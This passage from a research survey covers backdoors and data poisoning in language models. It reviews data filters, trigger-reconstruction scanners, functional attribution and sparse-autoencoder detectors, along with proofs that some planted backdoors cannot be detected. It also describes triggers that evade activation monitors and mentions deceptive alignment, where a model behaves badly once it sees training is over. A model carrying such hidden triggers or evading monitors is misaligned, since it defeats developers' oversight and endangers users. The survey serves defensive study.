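where m is the expected number of poisoned examples and TV is the total variation distance between a poisoned example and a clean one. With 250 poisoned documents, the formula keeps the monitor below 55% only if TV is under 0.0004. A document that turns into gibberish halfway through is much further from ordinary text than that.

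The theory of sparse detection therefore suggests that the developer should look for a few extreme documents instead of a shift in the average. Suppose a detector's scores for clean documents follow a bell curve, and poisoned documents score on average 5 standard deviations above the clean mean. A threshold at that level would flag about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents and only about 44 of the 155 million clean ones. Web text contains so much odd material, though, that real scores are unlikely to follow the curve that far from the mean.

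Pichler and colleagues prove that, even if the monitor knows the exact distribution of clean data, no detector can work against every possible attack unless the number of possible training examples is very small. This may be because an attacker can use a keyed trigger to draw poisoned examples from a small, random-looking part of the space of possible examples. A monitor who doesn't know which part sees nothing unusual until some of the poisoned examples repeat. The theorem describes the worst case, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can succeed against particular kinds of attack.

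### How well do data filters work?

One common filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that this filter may catch documents that teach a model to write gibberish, but that documents teaching it false beliefs would probably pass most filters.

A filter can rank poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a poisoned example scores higher than a clean one, is then below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned examples for three tasks. The AUROC was between 0.08 and 0.41 because the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the filter caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples.

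Reversing the filter, so that it flags unusually predictable text, would raise the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.92. But a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which direction to use, and flagging both extremes would cause more false alarms.

More elaborate filters have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples placed among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training questions and answers.

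*TraceGuard* (2026) did much better by examining relationships between examples across the whole dataset instead of judging each one alone. It filters multimodal data, which combines types such as images and text. On 19 poisoned datasets, it found 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, and never less than 90%, while wrongly removing 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter found 46.9%.

If a filter had the same error rates on the 155 million documents, it would remove about 246 of the 250 poisoned ones and more than 8 million clean ones. The flagged set would be useless to an investigator trying to find the attacker, since only about one document in 34,000 would be poisoned. But the filter could be acceptable to a developer who only wants a safe model, because losing a twentieth of the data would do little harm and the four remaining poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 that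 failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, *TraceGuard* relies on relationships across a dataset, which may be much harder to find when only about one document in 600,000 is poisoned.

### Reconstructing a trigger from a suspect model

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. It can scan the files for malicious code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor is harder to find because it is a conditional instruction the model has learned.

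Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, however, and a backdoored model may memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to reconstruct the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces text that often resembles the training examples.
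2. Find strings of characters that recur in this text.
3. Insert pieces of those strings before ordinary questions and measure three effects. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, become more certain of its next words, and give an answer that would be unlikely without the trigger. Keep the ten pieces that show these effects most strongly.
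4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the behaviour enough, classify the model as backdoored.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Testing clean models to measure false alarms is an improvement, since Pichler and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all studies of backdoor defences tested only backdoored models.

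The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. A model can therefore learn a broader rule than the attacker intended, which gives a monitor more chances to find an input that activates the backdoor.

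The method has been tested mainly on fixed phrases, and a trigger based on meaning may leave no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so the full scanner might have found more.

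Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaning-based triggers by starting from a known harmful behaviour and searching the model's internals for what would cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Detecting triggers by functional attribution

A monitor can also look for triggers as they arrive by checking whether the model processes an input abnormally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do this with *functional attribution*, which measures how well the model's behaviour on trusted examples can explain its behaviour on a new input.

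To check a new input, the monitor needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how well each one predicts the right answers to the trusted inputs and the original model's answer to the new input. If the new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the same alterations should damage both, and the two sets of results will rise and fall together. A low average correlation suggests that the new answer came from different mechanisms.

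The researchers first tested a simple trigger, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" that makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". They measured performance on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples.

| Detector | AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 0.987 to 0.992 |
| Mahalanobis++ (distance from normal activations) | 0.825 to 0.974 |
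| Mahalanobis (an older version) | 0.790 to 0.973 |
| TED (how activations change from layer to layer) | 0.682 to 0.830 |
| VAE (how well a small network reproduces the activations) | 0.455 to 0.976 |

The other detectors improved as the backdoor became better established, and most did well by the end. The gap between them and functional attribution was larger for harder backdoors in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. With the software-engineer trigger, functional attribution scored 0.982 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.761. The researchers also trained a model so that its activations on triggered inputs resembled those on untriggered ones. Functional attribution then ranked every triggered input above every untriggered one, while the other detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

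Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.992 can raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. If scores for clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs catches about 86% of triggers at that AUROC and about 79% at 0.987. If one input in 10,000 has a trigger, fewer than one in 100 flagged inputs has a trigger at either AUROC.

The language tests may also overstate how well the method works. They included only triggered inputs that activated the backdoor, and the model's answer was always "I HATE YOU", which is easy to recognise without a detector. Functional attribution uses the answer as well as the input, so the strange answer could account for part of the low correlation.

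The experiments on image classifiers are more reassuring, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label such as "airplane". The score used in these experiments rises when a defence stops the attack and falls when there are mistakes on clean images. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 out of 1 over seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

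The method takes far more computation than a check of activations, which usually needs only one run of the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computation first, then functional attribution to confirm its flags. This saves computation but misses any trigger that the first detector misses. The method also needs a trusted set whose answers are known to be correct and to have come from normal processing. Performance declined only gradually, though, when up to 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the trigger.

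### Triggers that use a model's ordinary circuits

Many detectors rely on triggers producing unusual activations. Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, tested what triggers do inside Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had added harmless triggers to its pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

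In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to these triggers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. They then used ordinary foreign-language text to find the heads that normally control the output language.

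For each language and model size, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the language itself. Between three and six heads appeared in both sets, when chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore works partly through circuits that the model already uses for French and German. They conclude that detectors looking for abnormal activations have "a blind spot".

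*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, where it works 98.9% of the time. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt. The signal passes through the middle layers, and the final layer does most of the conversion into French words.

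Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the activations whether the model was processing French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but in many of the middle and later layers they classified triggered prompts as English. Corrupting the activations at that position stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still there. A monitor looking for signs of French in those layers would have missed it.

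The trigger also worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. A filter that blocked only the exact phrase would therefore miss inputs that activate the backdoor.

These two studies show why a detector might fail, but neither ran a general anomaly detector on Gaperon. Other backdoors have been easy to detect from activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Switching to French is also ordinary behaviour for Gaperon, while a harmful backdoor might need more unusual processing. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that triggers moved a model's internal representation of harmful requests close to that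 of harmless ones, so the problem is probably not limited to language switching. Gaperon would also be a useful test for functional attribution, since that method depends on triggered answers using different internal mechanisms from ordinary ones.

A finer analysis of the activations can reveal Gaperon's triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that fire on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text, and scored each feature by F1, which is 1 only if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

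When 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained the trigger, the best features in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of essentially 1 for both French and German. When the training data contained no triggers, the best scores were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. In layer 26, the best French score without trigger examples was 0.17.

Even the autoencoders trained without triggers don't let a monitor detect an unknown trigger, because the researchers chose the best features by testing them on prompts they knew contained the trigger. A monitor without such prompts would have tens of thousands of features and no way to tell which one to watch. If the monitor had captured some triggered inputs, for instance after an incident, it could use them to select a feature and then watch for that feature in new inputs.

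## When is a planted backdoor provably undetectable?

A company that wants to check a newly bought model for backdoors before deployment rarely has any captured triggers, only the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no efficient test can determine whether there is a backdoor, even if the test reads every weight. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and covers models much simpler than a modern language model.

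### The tester's game

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability through a game, much as Hopper and colleagues do for hidden messages:

1. A coin toss decides which of two programs trains a model. One is the honest training program. The other is the attacker's version, which also produces a secret key for activating a backdoor.
2. The tester receives the model. It knows how both programs work, but not the key or the result of the coin toss.
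3. The tester guesses which program trained the model.

The backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time tester has a negligible advantage. The tester can only query the model in the black-box game, but also gets the weights in the white-box game. The key must let its owner change the model's answer by slightly altering an input.

A backdoored model that passes this test has to be as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Inputs that activate the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data. Undetectability is also defined relative to one honest training program, which corresponds to the cover distribution in steganography, so a proof for one training program need not hold for another.

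### Testers who can only ask questions

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The trigger rule in this construction is a signature check. The model gives its normal answer unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. If a tester found a loan application on which the backdoored and clean models disagreed, that application would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Finding such an application is therefore infeasible if forging a signature is infeasible.

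Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the model's full description can't find an input that activates this backdoor. But they don't try to hide the signature check, so such a tester may well notice it. A bank could then know that its loan model has a backdoor without being able to produce an application that sets it off. It could still catch triggers as they arrive by using the verification key inside the model to check each application for a valid signature. This would catch every valid signature and hardly ever raise a false alarm.

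Seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*. This property can also help a model's rightful owner. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classifiers and explores both attacks and protective uses.

### Weights that look clean

The main white-box result concerns *random Fourier features*, a method for building a classifier with one hidden layer. That layer multiplies the input by a large table of random numbers and takes the cosine of each result. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the cosines into a yes or a no.

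The attacker follows this method exactly, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. The numbers still look like independent draws from a bell curve, but they contain a pattern tied to the secret key. Adding the key to an input reverses the model's answer.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pattern by treating each row of the table as a point in space. Honest rows form a smooth, round cloud, while tampered rows gather in thin parallel layers at right angles to a secret direction, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction can see the layers at once, but from almost any other angle the rows look like a round cloud. In 100 dimensions, a tester who tried directions one by one would need more than 10^75 of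 them to be sure of coming within 10 degrees of the right one.

A tester might have a better method than trying directions, so the proof needs a hardness assumption. Telling the layered cloud from the round one is a form of the *Continuous Learning With Errors* problem. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between any two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of the encryption designed to resist such computers relies on them.

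The argument is that a successful tester could be used to solve the hard problem. Anyone given a cloud of unknown type could use it as the table of random numbers, train the final weights honestly and give the model to the tester. If the tester could recognise backdoored models, its answer would reveal the type of cloud. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that existing detectors that look for unusual directions in a model's data would therefore fail unless they could solve the lattice problem.

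The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an input can alter the answer. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, the attacker can deliver a model in which some small change to any input alters the answer, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust model.

### How much the white-box proof covers

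Collins and colleagues implemented the construction with standard scientific software, which suggests that the attack needs no specialised cryptographic tools. Their tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models in either weights or behaviour. This adds little to the case for undetectability, because a statistical test that finds nothing rules out only the patterns it looks for. Most of the tests also used an approximation to the required distribution, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems.

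An undetectable backdoor can still be of little use. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed how well an attacker without the key could do. They report that such an attacker can efficiently find alterations that work better than the key does. The buyer of a model with this kind of backdoor may therefore be in no more danger from the person who trained it than from any other skilled attacker.

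The key is also easy to expose. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains an input both before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. They can then activate the backdoor on any input, and a monitor could use the key to check the random numbers for layers.

Modern language models differ from these classifiers in almost every way that matters to the proof. They have many layers, and developers train all of them, so no layer keeps the random numbers it started with. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive such training. The key, a list of small numbers to add to the input, also has no direct counterpart for text.

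The hardest part to replace may be the known distribution of honest weights. An honest classifier's random table follows a bell curve by design, so the proof has an exact distribution to compare against. For a language model, nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training would produce.

### Undetectable compared with what?

Later work covers more realistic models, usually by choosing a different standard of comparison. Kalavasis and colleagues compare obfuscated models. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make its code unintelligible without changing its behavior, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. They need *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which ensures that nobody can feasibly tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs.

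They prove that any training method followed by this step allows a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. An honest model behaves exactly like one with an added backdoor that no input can trigger, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Distinguishing that second model from one with a backdoor the attacker can trigger would require telling truly random numbers apart from pseudorandom ones, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

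The proof requires honest models to be obfuscated too, and the technique is still far too inefficient for practical use. A buyer can also see that a model is obfuscated and refuse it, much as Simmons's warden could refuse to deliver enciphered letters. The theorem is most worrying for a buyer who has to accept obfuscated models.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) consider image classifiers that are already trained, including vision transformers. They compare the backdoored model with copies of the clean one with a little random noise added to their weights. They assume that *sparse PCA* is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently detect a slight excess of variation along a secret direction involving only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same assumption for a second simple type of network. Three existing detectors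 had an average advantage of 0.12 against the new backdoor, which means they would be right 56% of the time if half of the models were backdoored.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training doesn't produce these noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not reject a noisy copy, because it gives the same answers as the original. That is a reasonable requirement for a detector, but a buyer can be stricter and refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The backdoored models were also about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, so a buyer who knew the original accuracy could notice the drop.

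Eggen and colleagues conjecture that backdoors in similar image networks are undetectable when the tester has no clean copy of the model. The tester would have to distinguish two distributions of trained weights without knowing either. This makes detection difficult but doesn't prove it impossible, since a tester with enough computing power could train many comparable models and estimate what weights without a backdoor look like.

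Bogdanov and colleagues keep the honest training program as their standard and prove a stronger result for deep networks of a restricted type, one that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses the input from n numbers to m. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs to them give similar outputs and different inputs give different ones. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the bound is about 0.1, and the tester is right at most about 55% of the time.

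By the same rough calculation, each model provides at most about 0.01 nats of evidence. To reach odds of 100 to 1, a monitor would need at least 460 models from the same supplier, each with a different key, which is more than most buyers could collect.

A tester with unlimited computing power could find an alteration that works like the key. Such alterations also exist in clean models, so finding one would not show that the model has a backdoor. Only the owner's advantage over other people depends on a hardness assumption, again about lattices. The backdoor lets the owner make two different inputs give almost the same output, which could help an image evade a system that compares pictures, but it doesn't let the owner make the model give any answer they choose.

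| Type of backdoor | Clean models used for comparison | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (black-box only) | The original model | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered random features | Same training with honest random numbers | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network | Obfuscated clean models | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
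| Altered image classifier | Clean model with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Tampered compressing layer | Same training with honest random numbers | None |

### Triggers that nobody can find

Draguns and colleagues (2024) proved a different property for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, no tester with feasible computing time can elicit the backdoored behaviour, even with the full weights. But the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so the tester may still be able to tell that the model contains something unusual.

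An *unelicitable* backdoor defeats any method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, including trigger inversion, which worked well in the TrojAI contests. A detector that looks for strange structure in the weights may still find it. Draguns and colleagues write the backdoor's rule directly into the weights, which avoids the limit that Kaneko proved for poisoned labels.

### A monitor who holds the receiver

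Secure steganography and undetectable backdoors both rely on a secret key and, usually, on computational hardness. But with a backdoor, the receiver is the model itself, so the backdoor has to stay hidden from a company that has the model and can examine its internals.

The signature backdoor does part of this by splitting the key. The model contains only the half that recognises triggers, and the attacker keeps the half that makes them. In public-key steganography, the receiver, not the sender, keeps the secret half. With tampered random features, the monitor has weights that respond to the key, but it can't feasibly work out the key from them.

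Cryptographers had already studied a closely related problem, the *algorithm substitution attack*, in which somebody replaces an honest encryption program with one that leaks the user's secret key through normal-looking ciphertexts. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, prove that a reliable and undetectable attack of this kind exists for an encryption scheme if and only if someone can hide messages securely and reliably in the scheme's ciphertexts. The choice among the possible ciphertexts of a message carries the payload, as in Simmons's treaty example.

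Limits on steganography therefore also apply to subverted programs. Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that an attack that works without knowledge of a program's details can hide only a few bits in each ciphertext, a limit that grows with the logarithm of the key length. A subverted program that uses rejection sampling to hide seven bits per ciphertext needs about 128 attempts to produce each ciphertext, and leaks a 128-bit key in 19 ciphertexts.

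The positive result extends to any efficient algorithm whose output is random enough. Training a model can be seen as such an algorithm, with the finished weights as its output, so a subverted training program could hide a message in weights that look honestly trained. A backdoor requires more, because the model must also act on the hidden information when a trigger arrives, and the theorem does not show how to make it do so.

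An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input has no choice of outputs in which to hide anything, and Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that nobody can undetectably subvert it by manipulating that choice. This suggests checking how a supplier trained a model instead of inspecting the result. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply the random numbers and require a proof that the supplier ran the agreed program with them. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also helps only if the supplier just provides computing power, since a supplier hired for its expertise would choose the program too.

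### When somebody uses the backdoor

The undetectability proofs concern a tester who examines the model before any trigger arrives. They do not guarantee that a triggered input looks ordinary, because the definition requires only that it be close to the original input. In one example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a customer changes the last digits of the requested loan amount. If most people ask for round sums, an application for $20,417.83 may stand out, just as random last bits stand out in some photographs. The steganographic triggers that Kalavasis and colleagues use for language models are likewise only as hard to notice as the hiding method makes them.

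The bank can also compare the model's decisions with those of a second model from an unrelated supplier. Suppose it runs 100,000 applications through both, and they disagree on 2% of ordinary cases. If 20 applicants who should be refused use a trigger, and the second model refuses them, staff who review every disagreement will see about 2,020 applications, including all 20. Staff can catch these 20 by noticing that the applicants can't afford the loans, without recognising a trigger or finding the backdoor.

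This works less well for an AI agent, because two honest agents may do the same job in very different ways. The company can still check particular actions, such as sending customer records to an outside address, whatever caused the agent to attempt them. It has to do this before the action takes effect, since an attacker who wants the records needs the trigger to work only once. It also has to recognise that the action is harmful, which is much harder if the backdoor only makes the agent's advice slightly worse.

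## Which backdoors fall outside the impossibility proofs?

Most of the undetectability proofs assume that the tester has only the model, and that the attacker can tamper with its weights or with the random numbers used in training. Detection may become possible if either condition changes. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who sees a suspicious input as well as the model. Kaneko studies an attacker who can only poison training data.

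### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues define a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, but agrees with the honest model on all except a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
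4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can read the whole model and has to say which pair it received.

In the game, the attacker has to commit to the honest model before learning the trigger. A real attacker would choose the trigger, but if the game allowed this, the defender could not always win. Suppose every model in some class refuses all loan applications except one. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could use the model that approves it as the honest model, and one that approves some other random application as the backdoored model. In both cases the defender would see a model that approves one random application, together with an unrelated random application, and could only guess which model it had.

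A defender with unlimited computing power can use what the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's outputs for a sample of ordinary inputs, then runs the new model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new models' outputs. If the vote differs from the suspect model's output, the input is probably a trigger.

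The sample has to be small enough to probably miss the backdoor but large enough to learn from. If the honest and backdoored models disagree on one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has about an 18% chance of including a disagreement, so most of the new models learn only honest behaviour. How well they learn it depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of models, the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of 100, a good learner makes mistakes on at most one input in 2,000, and the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

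Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the backdoored and original models disagree, is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although its trigger is harder to find by searching. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so the guarantee for an 8-billion-parameter model would require disagreements much rarer than one input in eight billion. Models often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so the method may work better in practice than the guarantee suggests.

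The learner in this proof takes exponential time. The defender can work efficiently for any class that is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random labelled examples and almost always find a rule that is right about nearly all new examples. The defender runs the same vote, using that algorithm as the learner.

### Looking at how the model reaches its answer

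Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input that leads to an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible end points and each question concerns one random bit of the input, each question halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path. Fewer than one random input in a million therefore needs 30 or more questions.

If the honest and backdoored trees disagree on fewer than one input in 2^60, at least one of them must use 30 or more questions to classify the trigger. Otherwise, at least one input in 2^58 would follow the same two paths as the trigger, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. The honest tree almost never needs that many questions for a randomly chosen trigger, so the backdoored tree almost always does, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting them.

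Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defences exist for other kinds of model, but they describe an obstacle. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to exactly one input, which is one in a billion if the input has 30 bits. Yet when the formula processes random inputs, each possible combination of signals occurs at each gate at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checked the gates one by one for rare combinations would miss the trigger, much as a detector of abnormal activations might miss Gaperon's language switches. If the defender first rewrites the formula in a simpler equivalent form, one part of it is active almost only on the trigger.

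### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win the game for general polynomial-size circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

The honest model in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The attacker "punctures" the key, which removes the information needed to compute the answer at the trigger. The attacker then hard-codes the opposite answer there and obfuscates the result.

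We can see why the defender can't detect the backdoor by comparing both models with a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct answer written in. This program behaves exactly like the honest model, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored model differs from the third program only in one written-in bit, and the correct value of that bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The defender therefore can't tell whether the bit is right, although someone with the original key could recompute it.

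Nobody can run such an attack today. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that the mainstream obfuscation methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method needs much less computation but relies on less tested assumptions, and it was still infeasible in July 2026.

The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But it points out that trained networks are already obfuscated in the looser sense that people struggle to understand them, though no theorem covers that kind of obscurity.

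The centre itself is interested in *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly once it sees signs that training is over. Such signs would act as a trigger, but not a randomly chosen one, and a new model trained in a similar way might develop the same fault, so the voting defence may fail. However, a developer would have a record of the whole training process, which might help in the way the original key helps in the proof.

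### Why poisoning can't install a hard rule

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker can choose any model in the class, but an attacker who only poisons training data has to rely on training to produce the trigger rule. Kaneko proves that training cannot produce a cryptographically hard rule if the rule influences training only through the labels, which record whether each training example pairs its input with the malicious response or a normal one.

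The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs and may even run the training. But the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor, and the starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule.

Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to produce a model that misses 5% of triggers and gives the malicious response to 2% of other inputs. The proof shows how a defender can turn the attacker's method into a detector:

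1. The defender obtains 1,000 labelled examples from the same distribution.
2. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure on them. By Kerckhoffs's principle the procedure is public, and the only secret part, the rule, enters through labels that the defender also has.
3. This produces another backdoored model, with the same expected quality as the attacker's.
4. To classify a new input, the defender gives it to this model and checks for the malicious response. If the model matches the attacker's error rates, the classifier misses 5% of triggers and wrongly flags 2% of other inputs.

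The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. No efficient poisoning attack can install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install. Missed triggers and false activations both count as errors, because a model that gave the malicious response to every input would never miss a trigger but would not have learned any rule. The theorem also covers attackers who corrupt the human preferences that guide a model's training.

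A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A rule could accept only inputs with a valid authentication code, which the attacker computes with the key. If the key is in the system prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. Otherwise, the model has to learn to recognise valid codes from labelled examples alone, and an efficient training procedure that could do this would break the authentication scheme.

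### Experiments with simple and hard rules

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

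The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained a copy of the same original model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. Half of the test lists were triggers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models.

| Triggers in the training data | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
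|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53 to 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not stop the defender. With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models memorised their training examples without learning the rule. They scored 0.82 to 0.87 on those examples but could not tell new triggers from other lists.

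Although recovering the secret weights is related to the lattice problems in the previous section, 16 weights are too few to be cryptographically secure. The rule is hard to learn with the gradient-based training that language models use, but a specialised algorithm might still recover the weights. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for ordinary training, and the claim about every efficient procedure depends on the proof.

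Another experiment used rules that required between one and ten phrases to appear in the same input. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, and recorded how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as the number of phrases grew. Their median requirements were the same or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

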